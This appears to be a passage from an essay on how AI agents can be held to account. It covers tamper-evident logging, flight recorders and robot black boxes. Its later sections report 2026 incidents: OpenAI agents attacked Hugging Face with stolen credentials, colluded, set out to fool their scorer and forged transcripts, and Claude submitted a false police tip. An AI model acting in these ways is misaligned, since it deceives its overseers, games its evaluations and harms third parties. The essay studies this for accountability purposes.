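second entry: 7 × 31 + 50 = 267, so the hash is 67

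third entry: 7 × 67 + 12 = 481, so the hash is 81

The log still contains 75 and 37, so the change is obvious. Deleting the second entry would also break the chain, because the third hash depends on the second. The toy function gives entries numbered 58 and 158 the same hash, so someone could swap one for the other without being detected. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

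### Signing the entries

A hash chain contains no secret, so anyone who can edit the log can also recompute the hashes. A digital signature adds a secret, a private key that the signer uses to compute a code from a text. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code but cannot produce one. If the harness signs each hash, an intruder who rebuilds the chain cannot sign the new version.

Signing log entries protects them from the agent only if the agent cannot read the signing key. Aegis, the program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, is well placed to hold that key. Even then, a signature proves only who signed an entry, not that the entry is true. If the harness falsely records at 10:03 that the email contained only an address, it will still sign the entry.

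Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log on four levels.

| Level | Protection | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes bind them together |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | Outsiders can verify the log without relying on the system that produced it |

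Only two of the existing approaches surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The scale is useful for comparing techniques, but it does not account for who holds the key. A log that the retailer signs with its own key is at Level 3, even though the retailer can still rewrite it and sign it again.

Delay is a weak reason for staying at Level 0. Aegis signs and hash-chains its records with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls are delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

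### Proving one entry among a million

An auditor checking one entry against the latest hash in a chain has to recompute every later hash. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that this requires about 800 megabytes of evidence for one entry in a log of 80 million. Their own design, which is meant for logs kept by an untrusted party, needed three kilobytes.

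It uses a Merkle tree. The keeper hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. Suppose a log has eight entries, and an auditor who holds the root wants to check the third. The keeper supplies the entry and three hashes: h4 for the fourth entry, h12 for the first two together, and h5678 for the last four. The auditor hashes the third entry to get h3 and then computes:

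h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)

h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)

root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the result matches the root, the entry was in the log when the keeper issued that root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of eight entries needs three hashes (2^3 = 8) and a log of a million needs about 20 (2^20 = 1,048,576).

This is unusually helpful to an affected party. The retailer could give the customer the entry about their own data and about 20 hashes, and the customer could check that entry against a published root without seeing anyone else's entries.

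The tree supports a second kind of proof, which shows that yesterday's root and today's root cover the same entries up to yesterday. Without it, the retailer could go back to an earlier point and replace the entries after it, and each version of the log would look sound on its own.

The prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one core of a desktop computer from 2007. According to Crosby and Wallach, signing took 83.3 per cent of that time:

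1 second / 1,750 ≈ 0.57 milliseconds per entry

0.57 × 0.833 ≈ 0.48 milliseconds for the signature

### Why an outsider has to hold a hash

None of these techniques stops a record keeper from rebuilding the log. In the toy chain, the retailer can replace 75 and 37 with 67 and 81, sign the new hashes and hand over a log that passes every check.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package for AI agents, describes the remedy, in which a witness outside the keeper's control periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If a witness had stored "3 entries, hash 37" on the morning of the email, an auditor could recompute the first three hashes of the log produced in court, get 81 instead of 37 for the third, and know that someone had rewritten the log. The witness does not need to see any entries, so it need not learn anything about the customer.

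A witness protects only the entries already in the log when it stores the hash. If it stores one every hour on the hour, the retailer has 57 minutes to rewrite the 10:03 entry, and if it stores one only at midnight, the retailer has almost 14 hours. Even a daily hash would be valuable, because people usually have no reason to falsify an entry until somebody complains, and most complaints come more than a day later.

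Someone also has to check the hashes. Crosby and Wallach point out that a keeper who knows that nobody will check a particular hash can tamper with the entries behind it. A keeper could also show one log to the customer and another to a regulator, both with valid signatures. To prevent this, the people who receive hashes have to pass them on to auditors, or the keeper has to publish each hash where everyone sees the same one. At least one auditor must also be honest.

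### Events that nobody recorded

If the harness never wrote an entry for the email, the hash chain has no gap. The entry for the query at 10:02 comes right before the entry for closing the enquiry at 10:04, and the witness's hash matches. Two methods reduce this problem without removing it.

One way is to make it impossible to act without leaving a record. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, describe a hospital system that lets doctors open the files of other doctors' patients, since an emergency may require it. The system carries out only signed requests and logs each one, so a doctor who opens such a file leaves evidence. The retailer could do something similar by giving the email password only to a gateway that writes and signs a log entry before it sends anything.

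Some misconduct would still go undetected. Künnemann and colleagues note that nobody can detect every dishonest party, because two of them can pass a secret to each other without the judge noticing. They aim instead to identify whoever causes a violation, in systems where nobody can cause one without leaving evidence. Their hospital example also assumes that the access system is honest. The retailer's gateway would restrain the agent and most staff, but the retailer itself could reprogram the gateway.

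The other method is to compare the log with records that the retailer does not control. Surapani and colleagues observe that the agent that chooses an action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. Suppose the email service's log lists 214 messages from the agent's account on the day of the leak, and the retailer's log lists 213. An auditor can match the entries by time and recipient and find that the message missing from the retailer's log is the one to the courier.

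Matching fails if the outside party has already deleted its log or is willing to help with the concealment. It also cannot detect an action that affected nothing outside the retailer's own systems.

Scale is a further difficulty. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Help Net Security about an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. By Kuan's account, the company wrote that reconstructing them by hand was impractical and that it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Someone who read one action a minute without sleeping would need:

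17,600 / (60 × 24) ≈ 12.2 days

Software therefore has to do most of the matching.

### What flight recorders add

Aviation deals with distrust mainly through rules about who may investigate. Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and after a crash the airline does not decide alone what the recorder shows.

*ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) sets out the international rules for aviation accident investigations, which are in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. Each state must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulators and of anyone else who could interfere. The only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and it must be separate from any proceedings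 about blame or liability.

Annex 13 also bars the investigating state from releasing cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and certain other records for purposes other than the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. Pilots and mechanics may stop talking to investigators if they expect their words to be used against them.

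An Annex 13 investigation therefore provides the explanation in Bovens's definition of accountability and leaves the consequences to others. Even its safety recommendations are not binding. Strict liability is better at imposing consequences than at producing an explanation, so a bereaved family may need both.

The restrictions would suit only part of an inquiry into an AI agent. Annex 13 protects voice recordings, statements and investigators' opinions, but not the raw readings of the flight data recorder, because the protection is meant to encourage people to speak candidly. Employees at the retailer might well be more open with an investigator who promised not to pass on what they said. The harness will record a database query in the same way whether or not a court may read the entry, so there is much less reason to keep the log from the customer.

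The system works less well in practice than it was designed to. In October 2020, ICAO's audits showed worldwide implementation of about 49 per cent for laws against releasing cockpit recordings, and about 42 per cent for arrangements that keep safety and judicial investigations separate but cooperating. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that some states let criminal investigations override Annex 13, and that inquiries slow down when a state body is implicated as operator or regulator.

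In March 2026, ICAO amended the annex to deal with such conflicts of interest. Its new guidance suggests that a state delegate the investigation to another state or invite outside observers. The amendment also makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. It applies from 23 November 2028.

Pilots want stronger protection. IFALPA's *Use of Flight Recorders* (2023), a position paper by the international federation of pilots' associations, calls on ICAO to remove the exception that allows release. It also calls for cockpit voice recorders to keep only the current flight, arguing that longer recordings expose crews to more misuse. Shorter recordings would help keep crews' private conversations out of the newspapers, but investigators would lose evidence about a fault that first appeared on an earlier flight.

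### A black box for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store what the robot sensed and its relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot had caused an accident.

Someone has to investigate what a recorder captures. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) gives a fictional example in which an elderly woman called Rose falls at home and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why, because robots had no equivalent of an air accident investigation branch. The paper proposes a team with an independent leader, two independent experts, a manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior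 engineer from the manufacturer. The engineer is included partly because the investigators may need the manufacturer's help to get the data, so the party under investigation keeps some influence over the evidence.

The recorder in this story has no entry for Rose's fall, but it shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the home's sensors and had asked aloud for help, which Rose probably did not understand. The investigators could explain the missing entry because the recorder had also captured the robot's faults.

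*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), a draft open standard, later set out a more detailed design. Data can flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. Every recorder must store the name and contact details of a responsible person. Storing the code for the robot's decision, with the reason for it, is optional.

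The draft protects its records poorly against a dishonest keeper. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code that reveals accidental damage, but the draft specifies a non-cryptographic function, so anyone who changes a record can compute a new checksum. This is in effect Level 0 on the scale that Nian and colleagues use. The recorder also overwrites its oldest entries when it is full, so an owner could erase the evidence of an accident by leaving the robot running.

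*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) tests the idea on a staged accident. Volunteers played warehouse workers, and one wore a powered frame that helps the arms lift. Once a second, the frame's recorder took 12 readings, covering muscle signals, elbow positions, torque and temperature. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed everyone and then read the data.

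The investigators had two events to explain. In the first, a worker called Mike fell during a scuffle and accused Paul, who was wearing the frame, of pushing him. The recorder showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault had stopped it from capturing the muscle signals, so the investigators could not confidently rule out a push. In the second, Paul collapsed under a box. Every reading dropped to zero at that moment, which showed that the frame had lost power, as the organisers had planned. Paul's account alone could not have established this, because he remembered only that the frame had stopped responding.

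The exercise is good evidence that recordings and witnesses are more useful together. It did not test whether outsiders can trust records kept by someone with a motive to alter them, because nobody in the exercise had such a motive. The data went by Bluetooth to a laptop, which stored it in an ordinary spreadsheet-style file.

### Who should keep the log?

| Keeper | What an affected party gains | Main weakness |
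|---|---|---|
| The owner | Little, unless an outside witness holds the hashes | The owner can rewrite, delete or withhold the log |
| A third party, such as a hosted logging service | The owner cannot quietly change entries after sending them | The owner usually pays the service and may decide who can read the log |
| A regulator | A public body can read the log without the owner's consent | Everyone's data ends up in one place, and the state may itself be the actor |

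Moving the log to another keeper protects it against later changes but not against omissions, because no keeper can store an entry that the harness never sent. A third party is probably the best keeper for a firm that wants to convince its customers. Kuan told Help Net Security that vendors adopt such logs voluntarily "because it closes deals". That motive works for business customers who can refuse to sign a contract, but not for the shopper whose health note leaked, who never negotiated with the firm that built the agent.

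A regulator is a suitable recipient of the records when the people affected have no bargaining power, but sending it every log would be excessive. It would hold millions of health notes and addresses to investigate a few complaints, and would attract thieves.

Dividing the job avoids much of this. The retailer keeps the entries, an independent witness keeps the hashes, and a regulator or court can demand particular entries and check them against the hashes. The witness learns nothing about customers, and the regulator sees only what it asks for. The retailer can still destroy entries, but it can't replace them undetected. This arrangement would cost little, and for most agents it seems better than a single keeper.

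### The chats that OpenAI had to keep

People whose words are in a log may not want anyone to keep it. In their copyright case against OpenAI, news publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. If so, the surviving chats would understate the copying.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI objected that many privacy laws give users a right to deletion, and by May it had not told her whether it would separate or anonymise the chats without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to save deleted chats from then on, even where a privacy law might require it to erase them.

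Days later the judge refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. A few ChatGPT users, who were directly affected by the order, tried to intervene, but the court turned them away because they were not parties to the lawsuit, which left them no way to question it.

The two sides settled the matter in October. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that from 26 September, OpenAI no longer had a general duty to preserve deleted chats. It still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue saving the output of certain agreed accounts.

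In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs and concealing that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI replied in August that it had not violated the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search, according to Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. The penalty could bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million chats. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

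The publishers had a legitimate concern, since a log from which the most incriminating entries tend to disappear is misleading even if nobody at OpenAI meant it to be. But whether deleted chats contain more copying than others is a question about rates, and a random sample can answer it. Suppose OpenAI had kept 100,000 deleted chats chosen at random, and 1 per cent of them reproduced an article. The expected number and its typical sampling error are:

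100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 chats

√(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 31 chats

An error of about 3 per cent is small enough for a comparison with the surviving chats. Almost everyone else who had pressed "delete" would have had their chats erased.

### Recording without revealing

The retailer could protect its customers by recording less. Its log might keep the label "health" but omit the note's wording, although nobody could then tell from the log how sensitive the note was. Selective recording works best when the retailer knows which questions an investigator will ask.

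Halo-record keeps a redacted summary of each value. It finds the sensitive details to remove by searching for common formats of passwords and personal data. This search should catch a card number but could easily miss "cannot manage stairs", which has no special format and reveals more.

Halo-record also stores a hash of each value. People often assume that this hides the value, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. But anyone can run it forwards on every likely answer and look for a match. If the log contains the plain hash of a customer's date of birth, the possibilities over a century number:

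100 × 365 = 36,500

Hashing protects only text that nobody could guess, and most fields in a business log are short and predictable. A laptop can often try every possible value in well under a second, and a plain hash of "approved" or "not approved" takes at most two guesses. Merkle proofs have the same weakness, because the hashes that a retailer supplies to one customer could include a plain hash of another customer's entry.

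A cryptographic commitment fixes this by adding a long random number, r, to the message, m, before hashing:

c = H(r ‖ m)

The log contains only c, the hash of a random number r and the message m. If r is 128 bits long, anyone trying to guess the message would have to test each guess with about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values of r, which is far too many to try. To open the commitment later, the retailer reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c. The retailer cannot claim afterwards that the message was something else, because it would need a different text with the same hash.

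Commitments also let the retailer delete records without breaking a hash chain. Erasing a customer's note from a chained log would break the chain, but if the chain contains only the commitment, the retailer can erase the note and its random number and the hashes still match. Crosby and Wallach offer another way to delete, in which each branch of a Merkle tree carries a summary of the entries below it, such as their latest expiry date. The keeper can then remove a branch whose entries have all expired and prove to an auditor that it removed nothing it should have kept.

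A dishonest retailer could use the same method to destroy evidence by erasing the random number and claiming that the customer's privacy required it. But the commitment would remain in the log, with its time and its place in the chain. A court would know that the retailer had once held a record of the email and could no longer produce it, which supports an adverse inference much better than having no log at all. The harness could also send the customer r and m as soon as it wrote the entry. The customer would then learn about the leak the same morning, and could prove what the entry contained even after the retailer erased its own copy.

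## Do readable records amount to an account?

Suppose the retailer had kept a log of all ten of the agent's actions, with no blank fields and with hashes that matched those held by an independent witness, and the customer had it open on a screen. The customer would then have the information that Bovens's first stage calls for, but might not understand it. The reasons might also be missing, the retailer might refuse to answer questions, and nothing would have to change as a result.

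### Who reads the log?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models and data sets, analysed the evidence of an intrusion that month by an autonomous agent. The company's log of the intruder's actions contained more than 17,000 events, including decoy activity. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate the real damage from the decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

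Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because an investigator who submits thousands of attack commands looks much like an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. A smaller firm without such a model might have had to read the same log by hand.

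The log was also incomplete. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which includes only the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face could recover. Hugging Face had retrieved some of the intruder's own logs from an outside computer the intruder was using and matched them against its own platform's logs.

All this reading did not reveal who was responsible. On 16 July Hugging Face could describe the intrusion in detail but did not know which model was behind it. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI held full transcripts of what each agent wrote, did and received during those runs. But *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when it asked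 Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

In another case, a much shorter record went unread for much longer. On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* gives the main dates.

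| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip at 11:27 p.m. | 0 |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests | 5 |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports on a much wider search of its transcripts | 53 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | The police and Anthropic make the incident public | 83 |

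From the first night, Anthropic had the transcript and the police had the tip. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it.

Reading the tip earlier would have helped the police very little. It reported a sighting of someone "matching the description", but the page did not describe a suspect, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out. A careful officer could have worked out that the tip was worthless, but not that an AI system had written it. Only Anthropic's transcript showed that, so the police depended on Anthropic to read its own records.

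Anthropic began its review five days after the tip and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a batch of relevant ones. The next covered about 481 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic was searching for models that had broken into real systems, so a politely worded form from a different kind of test would probably not have stood out.

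Searching for everything odd at once is hard because of the numbers. Suppose the software wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 10,000, and a person needs five minutes to dismiss each one:

481,000,000 / 10,000 = 48,100 false alarms

48,100 × 5 / 60 ≈ 4,000 hours

That is about two years' work for one person, and the search found four incidents. A search broad enough to also catch strange form submissions would produce more false alarms.

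### How well does software find the error?

Someone who reads a log after a failure often wants to find the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correct action would have prevented the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models could find it. Their benchmark, Who and When, used failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time.

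Those models are now several generations old. A more recent test took place between late July and mid-August 2026, when OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied:

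$400,000 / 1,300 ≈ $308 per transcript

They could not have read the transcripts themselves in that time, so they gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained serious mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

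Some of the errors were errors of judgement. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader, checking the summary, suggested that the summary might have been too harsh because the other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

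The analysis of the records was not independent either, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that produced it, also ran about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

A few checks relied less on trusting the readers. To test how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages the agents had sent one another and looked for the action that had sent each one. An organisation without $400,000 could use the same approach, with software suggesting which passages matter and a person reading them in full before anyone is blamed.

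Even a perfect search for the decisive error could mislead the retailer. The earliest step whose correction would have prevented the leak is the lookup agent's query for the customer's whole record, so the software would identify the lookup agent. The employee who had given the agent access to whole records took none of the ten actions in the log, so the search would never identify that employee.

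### From actions to reasons

Hugging Face inferred from its evidence that the intruder wanted to steal the solutions to the test it was taking. Wijk and colleagues, who also had the agents' reasoning text, reached a different conclusion. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. They had already worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a code improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

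As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never added that check, so the agents could have handed in the codes and passed. Neither the agents' actions nor their reasoning text could have shown this, because it was a fact about OpenAI's set-up.

Reasoning text is unreliable evidence of why a model acts, but here the agents' communications gave it some support. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about tricking the scorer. The second explanation therefore has much stronger evidence behind it than Hugging Face's, although Hugging Face's inference was sensible given the information it had.

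Explaining why an agent did something doesn't justify it. Showing that someone was entitled to let the agent do it takes different evidence. *From Traceability to Justifiability* concentrates on this second problem, and defines a step as justifiable if the evidence available at the time licensed it. Unlike a provenance record, a check for justifiability can find that a step was unjustified.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* examines promotion, the step in which an organisation moves an AI system from one environment to another, usually from testing to live use. Suppose the retailer tests its agent in May, gets good results and approves it. In June the model provider releases a new version and the agent starts using it. Anyone can trace July's leaked email to an approved agent with a good test result. But the test was of a different model, so it did not justify using the agent that sent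 the email. The paper sets four conditions for a justifiable promotion.

| What must match | How the retailer could fail |
|---|---|
| The software tested and the software running | A developer rebuilds the program after the test |
| The model, instructions, tools and settings tested and those running | The provider updates the model |
| The test results and the configuration they describe | The retailer reuses May's results in June |
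| The approval and what the organisation deploys | The manager approved an agent that drafts emails, and staff let it send them |

*From Traceability to Justifiability* starts from a real case in which the field identifying what the test had covered was blank in all 14 evidence records for one build, and none of the system's own checks detected this. To find out whether ordinary records could support a check of this kind, the paper surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software or running AI models and agents. It graded everything twice, the second time without reference to the first.

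None of the 47 platforms automatically recorded a hash covering the model, instructions, tools and settings together. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for models and agents gave the combination a version number, which helps but may stay the same when the combination changes. On Vercel, for example, a routing rule can change which model answers without creating a new deployment. Only 8 of the 27 platforms for models and agents automatically recorded approvals, compared with 13 of the 20 conventional platforms, even though approvals seem most necessary for models and agents.

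A second study compared what 30 public software projects declared about their checks with the evidence they published. Fifteen were chosen because they used tools for attaching verifiable evidence to their releases. Seven of those 15 published only source code on the page examined, so there was no finished program to check. Of the seven that the study could assess, five did everything they declared. The projects were mostly conventional software, and the survey relied on what vendors write about their platforms, so neither study measured how well companies justify putting agents into use. But both show that a company would usually have to build the necessary record itself.

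Passing such a check shows only that the records match the required procedure. The retailer's manager could have tested an agent with access to every customer's health notes and then approved it, as required. The records would match, but the decision would still be a bad one, and the check would not show whether the manager had thought about it.

The Philadelphia case has the same gap. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic read the transcript and thought Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company added that its view might change. The instructions, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A transcript can show that the instructions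 had this hole, but not why the people who wrote them left it there or why they considered it acceptable to run the test on live websites.

### Seeing, auditing and their critics

Scholars had doubts about open records well before AI agents began keeping them. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford argue that people can look inside a system without understanding it, and they list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. Disclosure may achieve nothing if the people who see it have no power to act. A large enough disclosure can make the important part hard to find. A system may also change after someone has looked at it, as the retailer's agent did in June. Ananny and Crawford want investigators to look at how people and software work together, because much of what matters is outside the software.

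The best reply to Ananny and Crawford's criticism is that people can catch a false claim about a system without understanding all of it. Fujitsu's log of known errors in Horizon was enough to undermine the claim that branch shortfalls must be the subpostmasters' fault, so their lawyers did not have to understand every part of the system. But the legal challenge depended on experts, a court that could order disclosure and 555 claimants to share the cost. The reply does not help a single customer who receives a log by email. The criticism remains strong against companies that publish records and treat that as the end of their obligations.

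Power's objection concerns professional readers. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argues that auditing had spread through British public life as a ritual that produced reassurance. Auditors increasingly checked an organisation's system of controls instead of its work, and organisations learned to produce whatever the auditors looked for. The retailer could easily do the same with its new approval field. If an employee approves 200 emails an hour, the time for each is:

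3,600 seconds / 200 = 18 seconds

An auditor who checks that every email has an approval will find nothing wrong.

OpenAI's agents went further than the employee. They expected software to judge their transcripts, so they worked hard on how the transcripts would look. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents in their data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7 per cent succeeded in making the transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they point out that better forgeries would have been harder to find.

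Power's critics can cite evidence that audits work when they are set up well. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

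So the ritual is not inevitable, and it matters a good deal who appoints the reader of the records. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues write that the risk of discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have had to weigh that risk.

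### Somebody to question

Claude ended its false tip by asking the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but the name and contact fields were blank. Until Anthropic came forward, the police had a readable record but nobody to ask about it. Representatives of Anthropic and the police met on 8 October, the day after the company came forward, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

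The OpenAI investigation shows how much readers gain from being able to ask questions about the records. On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this left gaps, and OpenAI later added 1,196 more, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators had also thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of some project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that handed out tasks to hundreds of others. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

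The two sides had agreed on seven questions, which covered what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective and whether its planned remedies were adequate. A forum would need answers on these points before it could judge OpenAI rather than its agents.

About 95 per cent of the agents were running an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so nobody could question it. Its answers would have been doubtful evidence, but the investigators also could not rerun it to see what it would do under slightly different conditions.

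Hugging Face, which had suffered the intrusion, had to wait for an explanation from OpenAI, which owned the agents. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23 pages with what OpenAI had published. At that stage, Hugging Face had told the public more about the attack than OpenAI had, although it knew less about why the attack had happened. OpenAI later issued a fuller report.

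### What the power to stop an agent supplies

The owner of an AI system can normally stop it, overrule it or reverse what it did. The owner can also change how the system behaves, restrict what it can access, or shut it down altogether. After its incidents, Anthropic changed Claude's training, cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations and ended the automated process that had produced the false tip.

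Like reconfiguring the retailer's email agent, these measures are repairs, and it is much less clear that they work as sanctions. The agents in the OpenAI incident faced something like a penalty, since a wrong move could make them fail their task. But the threat of failure has little force once an agent expects to fail anyway. Some agents had seen a secret code too early and therefore considered themselves already disqualified. Other agents recruited them, along with agents that had little of their computing budget left, for experiments that were likely to wreck the recruits' own runs.

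An AI system can be stopped without anyone explaining why it acted. Hugging Face shut the intruder out of its systems on 13 July, and three days later it still did not know which model was involved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that stops models automatically. If a model tries aggressively to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets onto the internet, the software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The consequence therefore comes before any explanation, and whether anyone learns why it happened depends on what that person does with the alert.

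Shutting a system down can make an account harder to obtain, as it did when OpenAI made its research model inaccessible. The precaution was reasonable because the model had just taken part in an attack on another company. OpenAI encrypted the model and did not say it had destroyed it, so a court or regulator might still be able to have it examined.

Anthropic could end its own test, but someone else has to impose consequences on the company. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay unacceptable and demanded better safeguards. The US government went a little further. On 9 October, officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. In the Hugging Face case, Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI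 under the US law against computer fraud. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the incident, and the company calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

| Party | What it could read | Whom it could question | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's transcript | Its own staff | The test, the training and Claude's internet access |
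| Philadelphia police | The tip | Anthropic, from 7 October | Nothing at Anthropic |
| OpenAI | The agents' transcripts and messages | Its own staff | The tests and the models |
| Hugging Face | Its own logs and some of the agents' | OpenAI, once it knew who was responsible | Access to its own systems |
| METR and Redwood investigators | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | OpenAI researchers, on the agreed questions | Nothing at OpenAI |

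The owners had everything in the table, including control, but were still slow to find out what their systems had done. They had no account of it until somebody read the transcripts. The investigators lacked that control. They read more than any other outsider and could ask for more, but OpenAI was free to ignore their conclusions.

Even with a perfect log, the retailer's customer is in a weaker position than the investigators were. The customer can see that the lookup agent fetched the whole record at 10:02, and may be the first person to notice. But if the retailer does not reply and no court or regulator takes up the question, the agent will still have access to the health notes when the next courier writes.
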